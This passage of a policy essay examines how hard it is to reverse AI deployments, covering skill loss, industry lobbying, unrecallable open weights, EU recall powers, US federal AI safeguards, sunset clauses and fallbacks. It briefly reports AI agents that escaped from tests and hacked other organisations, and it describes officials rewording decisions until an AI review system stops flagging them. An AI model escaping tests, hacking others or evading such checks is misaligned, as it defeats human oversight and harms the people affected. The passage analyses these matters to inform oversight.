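The school experiment did assign students at random, but they were learning new material, so those who relied on GPT-4 probably failed to gain a skill rather than lost one. Another group used a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and did about as well in the exam as students without AI. This result is better evidence that good design can prevent the loss than that people can recover from it, although Park and colleagues describe it as support for their account of recovery.

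Organisations have recovered lost skills, sometimes at great expense. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in the GPS era and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack GPS. American nuclear weapons laboratories had more trouble remaking Fogbank, a classified material used in some warheads. They stopped making it around 1989, kept few records and lost most of the staff who understood it. When they needed it again, they spent years and tens of millions of dollars working out how to make it.

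These cases suggest that an agency should worry about staff turnover as well as forgetting. Suppose 100 caseworkers learned to judge claims by hand, a tenth of those remaining leave each year, and their replacements only ever work with AI. After five years 59 of the original staff remain, and after ten years 35, so the agency loses most of its ability to work without AI even if no individual forgets anything.

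Regular practice could slow the loss. The US aviation regulator recommends that airline pilots fly by hand more often. In Park and colleagues' simulations, with AI capability at 0.90, making people do a fifth of their work without AI nearly doubled the skill they kept, from 0.16 to 0.31. That is still less than a third of full skill, and people had to do two-fifths of the work themselves to keep more than half. These figures depend on the same untested equations, so they are a poor basis for setting a practice quota. The case for some practice is stronger because it depends only on the well-supported idea that unused skills fade.

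### Money on both sides

AI companies and their investors have organised politically much earlier than most dependent groups did. Leading the Future, a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The fund aimed to influence the 2026 US elections and to replace differing state AI laws with a national policy. The first candidate it chose to oppose was Alex Bores, a New York legislator running for Congress who had sponsored a state AI safety law. Meta also set up its own political funds.

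The fund followed a model that the cryptocurrency industry had used in 2024. The industry's main fund and its affiliates spent about $40 million against Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a critic of cryptocurrency, and he lost. Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points on the same day, so Brown might have lost anyway. But other politicians could see that they might face similar spending if they opposed the industry, and a fund can gain influence this way even if its advertisements change few votes.

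The AI industry is divided, however. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Politicians who want to regulate AI can therefore also get support funded by an AI company, although Anthropic would presumably be less willing to support someone who wanted to withdraw its own products.

The industry does not always win. In 2025 large technology companies supported a proposal in Congress for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered federal officials to challenge state AI laws in court, which gave the industry some of what it had failed to get from Congress. Trump similarly helped TikTok's owner by postponing enforcement of the law Congress had passed against it.

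AI investment gives governments another reason to hesitate. Microsoft alone signed $130 billion of data-centre leases, according to The Irish Times' *Microsoft signs $130bn in data centre leases* (2026). The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in computing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only about 4 percent of the economy. The 92 percent figure overstates how much the economy depended on AI, because it includes investment unrelated to AI and much of the equipment was imported. Without the boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might also have helped other industries. Still, a government that threatened this investment would risk a recession, which voters would notice quickly.

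Most of this spending gives investors little reason to defend any particular deployment. A data centre can run a safer chatbot as easily as a harmful one, so its owner loses little if a government withdraws one product and customers switch to another. Investors have much more reason to resist a limit on AI as a whole.

Companies can also threaten to leave. The Centre for Future Generations notes that large technology firms have repeatedly used this threat in negotiations, with mixed results. Facebook blocked news in Australia in February 2021 over a law requiring it to pay publishers, and restored it about a week later after the government agreed to changes. Meta blocked news in Canada over a similar law in 2023, but Canada kept its law and the news stayed blocked.

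Some of the industry's power comes from technical decisions that attract little public attention. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, studied four older tools that were meant to serve their users, including ad blockers and spam filters. In 2019 Google announced that it would redesign how extensions work in its Chrome browser. Ad blockers could previously inspect and stop each request a page made, but the new design required them to submit a limited list of rules in advance. Google did not ban any ad blocker, and defended the change as an improvement in security and speed. Users who wanted the older, more capable blockers had to switch browsers.

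Spam filters improved greatly, but people outside the industry lost most of their organised ability to challenge how email providers filtered messages. Users of an AI system could likewise be satisfied with it while losing the means to investigate or contest it. Gamba and colleagues see early signs of this in the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Platform companies sit on the board of the foundation that governs it, and user groups have no formal place there. The standard is still young enough to change. In the four histories, which are not a random sample, outsiders kept more influence where they had a formal way to object, such as the US financial regulator's rulemaking process.

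Opposition to AI is also growing. The Tony Blair Institute reports that hundreds of people joined a march against AI in London in February 2026, while the same organisers had attracted only a few dozen the year before. The institute's polling found that 45 percent of British adults saw AI as a risk to society and 16 percent saw it as an opportunity. Attitudes differ greatly by country, and 76 percent of people in India said they trusted AI. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (McClain, 2026) reports that young Americans are among the most frequent users of chatbots but also the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves.

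Disputes over data centres show how this opposition can become organised. People who live near a proposed site may face noise, heavy demand for water and higher electricity bills, so each has a lot at stake and knows whom to blame. They can also complain to a local council that has the power to reject the project. By early 2025, local opposition had blocked about $18 billion of American data-centre projects and delayed about $46 billion more, according to Data Center Watch, a research project. More local governments have since passed restrictions, and some members of Congress have proposed a national moratorium.

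The electricity grid was the obstacle around Dublin. Data centres used more than a fifth of Ireland's electricity by 2023, and the grid operator paused new connections in the area for several years. The Tony Blair Institute, which wants governments to adopt AI faster, argues that such measures don't solve the underlying problems.

Stopping a new data centre is much easier than reversing a deployment, because nobody depends on the data centre yet. The company may also build it somewhere else. After Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large project in August 2025, the developer pursued it outside the city. These disputes are therefore good evidence that AI companies can lose to organised opponents, but weak evidence that voters would give up AI services they already use.

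### Why nobody can recall a released model

A hosted AI model runs on computers that its owner controls. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, customers lost access the same day, including those who were attached to it. A government that can compel the owner can end the service in the same way.

Some companies also publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone who downloads them can run the model on their own computers, alter it and pass it on without the company's help. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a single portable drive. People can keep using and copying a downloaded model after the company stops offering it, whereas leaded petrol runs out once factories stop making it.

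In 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but someone posted the weights online about a week later. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, from a popular site for sharing models, but other people uploaded their own copies. South Korea's pause on downloads of the DeepSeek app did not restrict access to the model's weights, which DeepSeek had already published.

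A government could end most use of an open model. Few people have the equipment or the patience to run a large one themselves, so most would use one through a company that the government could regulate. Most hospitals, banks and public agencies would obey a ban. Old copies also become somewhat less appealing as better models appear.

Whether a ban that stops most use is enough depends on the kind of harm. Suppose 100 million people use a model and a ban stops 99 percent of them. If the harm comes from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, the ban removes nearly all of it. But if one person acting alone could use the model to build a weapon, a million people would still have access to it.

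Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, is concerned mainly with that second kind of danger. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that favours halting the development of more powerful AI. He examines 15 developments that could stop governments from restraining frontier AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. These are the ones closest to the politics of dependence and the problem of copying:

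| Development | Barnett's rating |
|---|---|
| AI companies gain political influence | Reversible |
| States refuse international inspections | Reversible |
| Society comes to depend on AI, or the public supports it | Difficult to reverse |
| A company develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible to reverse |
| Someone releases such a model | Almost impossible to reverse |

He uses "catastrophically dangerous" to cover models that could cause a catastrophe directly, models that could do much to help build a model that would cause one, and models that someone could modify to do either.

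Barnett thinks that developing such a model is almost as hard to undo as releasing it, even if the company that owns it keeps it private. Training leaves copies of the weights on many chips, as well as saved versions from earlier in the process. The company could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it. A rival government would have to trust the company, and might build its own model in case the claim was false. Running a model is also much easier to hide than training it, because it takes only a few specialised chips, while training may take 10,000 to 100,000.

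The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and the one for company influence may be too optimistic. In Barnett's own analysis, dependence and company influence make each other worse. If a company is powerful because millions of people rely on it, a government may not be able to reduce the company's influence until people depend on it less. His rating is more plausible when influence comes from campaign money, since a new election law or a divided industry could weaken that influence.

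He also argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. This argument applies more strongly to releasing model weights than to depending on a hosted service. A company that keeps its weights private can still release them later, but it cannot take them back after release. A government that waits too long to withdraw a hosted service usually faces a higher bill, as Britain did with Horizon, but it can still afford to withdraw the service.

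Barnett asks whether governments could stop companies from training more powerful models, not whether they could withdraw systems already in use. He would ideally let people keep using existing AI, because that would make restraint less economically damaging and less politically difficult. On Pierson's argument, people who rely on today's chatbots would resist less because they would lose only the improvements they expected. A government that tried to withdraw the chatbots themselves would not have these advantages.

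## Whether exit provisions work when they are used

If AI leaves less time for correction, governments will depend more on exit provisions, which are rules set in advance that make a deployment easier to end. Officials have used some of these rules to stop AI systems, but rarely ones that many people relied on. The best evidence on expiry dates and fallbacks therefore comes from other fields.

### The European Union's recall powers

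The EU's AI Act lets authorities withdraw or recall AI systems. Withdrawal keeps a system from reaching new customers. Recall takes it back from organisations that already have it, or disables it, so recall could end a deployment.

National authorities oversee most AI systems, which are finished products such as a tool that ranks job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority that finds a risky system in breach of the AI Act must require the company to fix, withdraw or recall it. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system.

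The European Commission oversees general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it may "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its global annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's AI Office can negotiate first, and if the company offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Most cases will probably end in an agreement that keeps the model on sale.

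The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026, and has not recalled anything. In October it wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that by early December it had "only sent requests for information", although formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Act may not cover models that escape during testing, because it exempts research (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Even a successful case would be weak evidence of how the Commission would treat a model that millions of Europeans use every day.

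Most of the rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but a regulation published that July postponed them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into other products. The technical standards were late, and lawmakers wanted companies to have them before the rules applied. The same regulation gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

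The delay matters more because Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already in use when the rules take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts using a hiring tool in November 2027 could run it for years outside most of the Act, while a rival that starts a few weeks later would have to comply. The Act's outright bans apply to both companies, but as worded, the exemption seems to cover the recall power too, so regulators might not be able to use it against the first company's tool. But public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they don't change.

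The Act's preamble, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, gives "ensuring continuity of the use of AI systems" as part of the justification for the exemption. American law gave similar protection to existing chemicals such as asbestos.

### Cruise's permits and orders to delete models

California used its power to stop a deployment about three weeks after a serious crash. In August 2023, state regulators allowed Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, to charge for driverless taxi rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car struck her, stopped, and then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. On October 24, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented information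 about their safety.

The suspension had no end date, so Cruise had to satisfy the department before its driverless cars could return, and they never did. The company halted driverless operations across the country two days after the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Because Cruise operated under a permit, the department could suspend its service without first persuading a legislature or winning a lawsuit. The lack of trust between the department and Cruise also counted against the company. But the suspension was a weak test of dependence, because the full service was only ten weeks old and passengers could take an ordinary taxi or a driverless car from Waymo, a competitor. Waymo kept its permits and later expanded, so California had reversed one company's deployment but not the use of driverless taxis.

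The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has gone further, at least formally, by ordering companies to delete models. In 2021 it told Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to destroy facial recognition models trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. Everalbum had already closed the app and renamed itself Paravision. It said its newest model did not use those pictures, and it kept selling facial recognition. In 2022 the FTC ordered WW, formerly Weight Watchers, to delete models built on data illegally collected from children. A year later it banned the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which had stopped using facial recognition in 2020, from using it in its shops for five years.

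The orders punished misconduct and, in Rite Aid's case, prevented the company from bringing its system back. None of the three took away a service that many customers still relied on. A deletion order would be a powerful threat against a company whose main product depended on a single model, but the FTC has not yet used one against such a company.

A later government can also cancel such an order. In December 2024 the FTC issued a final order barring Rytr, a small AI writing company, from selling a tool for generating customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, the FTC set the order aside, citing the Trump administration's plan to promote AI.

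### The American duty to stop

A recall power has no effect until an official decides to use it. For the government's own AI, the White House budget office instead set a deadline. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) gave federal agencies a year to put minimum safeguards around "high-impact" AI and required them to "safely discontinue" any system that still lacked them on April 3, 2026.

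Under this memorandum, M-25-21, AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The safeguards include testing before use, a written assessment of likely effects, continued monitoring, trained operators, and a way for people to appeal to a human. An official must also sign to accept the risk, which makes it harder for the agency to claim later that nobody was responsible, as Weaver's blame-avoiding politician would prefer to do.

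An agency can keep a system without all the safeguards in three ways. It can decide that the system is not high-impact, or run it as a pilot of limited size and length. Its chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase risks or create an "unacceptable impediment" to critical work. The rule does not cover intelligence agencies or national security systems.

After the deadline passed, reporters asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives their answers. The Department of Homeland Security, one of the heaviest users of high-impact AI, did not publish its changes until July, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The table combines information from both articles.

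| What the agency did | Cases described |
|---|---|
| Retired a high-impact use or moved it back to an earlier stage | Veterans Affairs 4, Homeland Security 4, State 1 |
| Decided a use was not high-impact after all | Energy 2, Homeland Security at least 2, Environmental Protection Agency 1 |
| Waived a safeguard | Energy 1, for a document search tool it did not class as high-impact |

These nine retirements and demotions are a minimum, because the Department of Labor and NASA also said they had stopped or removed systems that fell short but did not say how many. But Veterans Affairs kept 90 high-impact uses running, and the State Department's retired system had only been a pilot.

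The most interesting case is Hurricane Score, because a seven-year-old system is a better test of dependence than a pilot. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used it since 2019 to rate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. The department gave no reason for retiring it, so the deadline may have had nothing to do with the decision, and officers may now make the same judgement with other software. ICE also moved a licence-plate tool that had been operating since September 2025 back to pilot status, which exempts it from most of the safeguards, and deleted the entries describing those safeguards.

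Agencies rarely used waivers, probably because they had easier options. A waiver requires a written risk assessment, a report to the budget office within 30 days and a new certification every year. Reclassifying a system also requires a written explanation, but Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without publishing one, and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed.

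The government's personnel office then made reclassification easier. In August 2026 it advised that AI for evaluating job applicants is usually not high-impact if an official independently reviews the evidence and adopts the result. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who objected that a recommendation can strongly influence a hiring decision without being subject to the safeguards. The personnel office had already argued that some agencies were too cautious, and that treating every hiring tool as dangerous kept useful ones out. Both points can be right, but an official who approves a hundred AI summaries a day is unlikely to review each one independently, and agencies have little reason to check whether the official does.

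Internal watchdogs have also found weak record-keeping. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the Small Business Administration's inspector general called for better classification in September, after the agency had reported no high-impact AI in April. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026) describes inconsistent tracking of data checks on the IRS's high-impact models.

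The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so a person harmed by a non-compliant system cannot sue under it to enforce the duty. Several departments had published no update when reporters checked in April, and Homeland Security went more than three months past the deadline without any visible penalty.

The duty to stop non-compliant systems has at least survived a change of party. President Biden's budget office told agencies to stop them by December 1, 2024. The Trump administration replaced that rule with one that kept the duty but extended the deadline by 16 months. Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the new rule also added the exemption for pilots, loosened the standard for waivers, and left more to agencies, whose staff and expertise vary widely.

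### Whether expiry dates end anything

A sunset clause ends a law or programme on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Between 1976 and 1981, 36 American states passed laws that put many of their agencies on such a timetable. In 1982 Common Cause, a campaign group that had promoted the idea, found that states had reviewed about 1,500 agencies and abolished nearly one in five. Many of those abolished were small licensing boards with few defenders. The reviews took a lot of time, and by 1990 about a third of the states had repealed or suspended their laws.

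An expiry date makes the most difference when neither side can win a vote. If supporters can pass a renewal with probability *p* and opponents can pass a repeal with probability *q*, a programme without an expiry date ends with probability *q*, and a programme with one ends with probability 1 − *p*. The difference, 1 − *p* − *q*, is the probability of deadlock. For an obscure system with *p* at 50 percent and *q* at 10 percent, an expiry date raises the chance of ending from 10 to 50 percent. For a popular chatbot with *p* at 90 percent and *q* at 5 percent, it raises the chance only from 5 to 10 percent.

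In 1994 the US Congress banned many semi-automatic "assault weapons" for ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52–47 to attach a renewal to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill 90–8. With Congress deadlocked, the ban lapsed that September, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. The expiry date helped the gun industry because it applied to the restriction rather than the product. A temporary ban on an AI system would likewise favour the system's supporters when the ban expired.

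Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators obtain business records, had an expiration date that Congress repeatedly extended, sometimes by only a few weeks. The National Security Agency used the section to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. After Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, supporters could not pass another extension without changes. The power lapsed on June 1, 2015, and Congress restored it the next day in a law that ended the bulk collection. It lapsed again in March 2020 when the two chambers failed to agree, although investigators could still use it in cases that had already begun. For most of two decades the expiration date led to routine renewals, but once the harm was public, critics could demand changes in return for the votes supporters needed.

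Expiry dates can also threaten services that nobody wants to end. In 2017 the Texas board that licenses doctors was due to expire. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up the bill to renew it because he wanted to force a special session on unrelated measures, including limits on which bathrooms transgender people could use. The legislature renewed the board in that session. An expiry date on an AI system that an agency needs to pay claims would give politicians the same leverage.

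Repeated renewals can also encourage political donations. The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argued in 2006 that temporary tax breaks let legislators collect donations from the beneficiaries each time the deadline approached. AI vendors would have the same reason to donate. Review by an independent body before each vote would make routine renewal more embarrassing, though it would not remove the incentive.

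### What a fallback costs

Keeping some work in human hands costs less than it sounds. An agency that handles a million claims a year might spend $20 on each claim by hand or $2 with AI. Leaving a tenth of the claims to people would cost $1.8 million a year more than automating them all, which is a tenth of what full automation would save. If the agency has a 5 percent chance each year of having to leave the system, keeping that human capacity pays for itself on average if it cuts the cost of leaving by at least $36 million.

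But even if those employees doubled their output, four-fifths of the claims would have to wait. They would be most useful for training recruits and handling the most urgent cases. According to Will, the Agriculture Department official who called human checks untenable would rely on giving AI agents "minimal privileges" and monitoring the network. Those measures could limit the damage from a faulty agent, but they would not provide anyone to do its work after the department switched it off.

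Data is easier to protect, provided the agency does so before signing the contract. Under M-25-21, agencies should keep sufficient rights to their data and consider terms that prevent vendor lock-in. This is advice, unlike the duty to stop, which is mandatory, so an agency could comply with the memorandum and still have no practical way to leave.

A second supplier is the expensive option because the buyer pays for two sets of development, testing and staff training. In 2014 NASA awarded Boeing up to $4.2 billion and SpaceX up to $2.6 billion to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. When Boeing's Starliner had thruster failures and helium leaks on its first crewed flight in 2024, NASA was able to send it home empty because it had another way to bring back the two astronauts. They returned in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

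A maintained alternative can make a reversal possible under time pressure, as it did with Virginia's voting machines. In the summer of 2017, hackers at a conference broke into several models of voting machine. On September 8, two months before a statewide election, the state's elections board withdrew approval from every paperless touchscreen machine. The twenty-two cities and counties still using them switched to paper ballots and electronic scanners in time, because most of Virginia already voted that way and the state already had approved equipment, suppliers and procedures. Unlike Horizon, which post offices needed every day, the machines were idle between elections.

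### When oversight procedures entrench AI

Safeguards may themselves make AI harder to remove. Peterson (2026) notes in *AI Governance under Political Turnover* that an agency can use an unpredictable AI model for official decisions only if it can defend the results. The agency therefore builds a layer of fixed criteria, tests and records around the model to determine what passes and what an official must examine, and this layer remains in place after the government that built it leaves office.

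A later government that wanted to turn a regulator against its opponents would once have had to persuade many officials, any of whom might refuse or leak the plan. With an AI-based review process, it could submit a decision, see whether the system flagged it, and reword the justification until it passed.

Peterson puts the chance that such an attempt succeeds at

*P* = 1 − e^−(*μ*₀ + *ηxs*),

where *x* is how widely the government uses the process, *s* is how standardised it is, *μ*₀ is the risk that exists without it, and *η* is higher when safeguards are weak. The two design choices tend to grow together, because an agency with few human reviewers can expand only by settling more cases with fixed rules. For illustration, let *μ*₀ be 0.05 and *η* be 1. If *x* is 0.2 and *s* is 0.4, *P* is 12 percent. Doubling both raises it to 31 percent.

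Standardisation also makes open lawbreaking easier to catch, so the first steps can reduce total risk. Peterson argues that this benefit shrinks with each further step while the line keeps getting easier to learn, and that beyond some point more standardisation does more harm than good. Records that help outside overseers, however, always reduce risk in the model, so keeping fewer of them is not the answer.

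The model also explains why a later, well-meaning government may not undo the expansion. A budget crisis pushes agencies to automate, and offices then organise their work around the new procedures. When the crisis ends, the government repairs the riskiest parts but stops when the next repair no longer seems worthwhile. It can end up with a more dangerous system than it would have chosen if it were starting from scratch.

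This is a theory without data, and it concerns deliberate abuse more than ordinary error. Peterson accepts that clearer rules might reduce the ambiguity that can conceal abuse, which would weaken the result. American agencies' reclassifications fit one part of the argument, since officials quickly learned that a tool escapes most of the safeguards if it is not the "principal basis" of a decision. But the agencies reclassified the tools openly, and some of those tools may really be low-risk.

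Peterson proposes limiting how many versions of a decision political officials can submit, separating the people who test a system from those who use it, and speeding up appeals. The paper also warns that a trick that works on one AI system may work on others. In that case, a second supplier would offer less protection than NASA's did, particularly if both products used the same underlying model.

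### Who has to act

Exit provisions differ most in what happens if nobody does anything.

| Provision | If nobody acts | Who has to act to change that |
|---|---|---|
| EU recall power | The system stays | A regulator, probably under pressure from critics |
| Permit the regulator can suspend | The system stays until suspension, then stays off | The regulator first, then the company |
| Duty to stop under M-25-21 | A system without safeguards should end | The agency that wants to keep it, which also decides whether the duty applies |
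| Expiry date on the system's authority | The system ends | Its supporters |
| Maintained fallback | The system stays | Its opponents, at a lower cost |

An expiry date most clearly shifts the burden from people who want to stop a system to people who want to keep it. A suspended permit also shifts the burden, but only after a regulator has acted. M-25-21 was meant to shift it from the start, and would do so better if someone outside the agency decided which systems were high-impact. Recall powers leave the burden with opponents, who must get a regulator to confront a company and its users.

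An expiry date shifts the burden onto a system's supporters, who must justify keeping it. A fallback does not shift that burden, but an expiry date may achieve little without one. If letting the system lapse would stop benefit payments, legislators will renew it, whatever they think of the harm. When caseworkers can take over the next morning, supporters have to defend the system on its merits.
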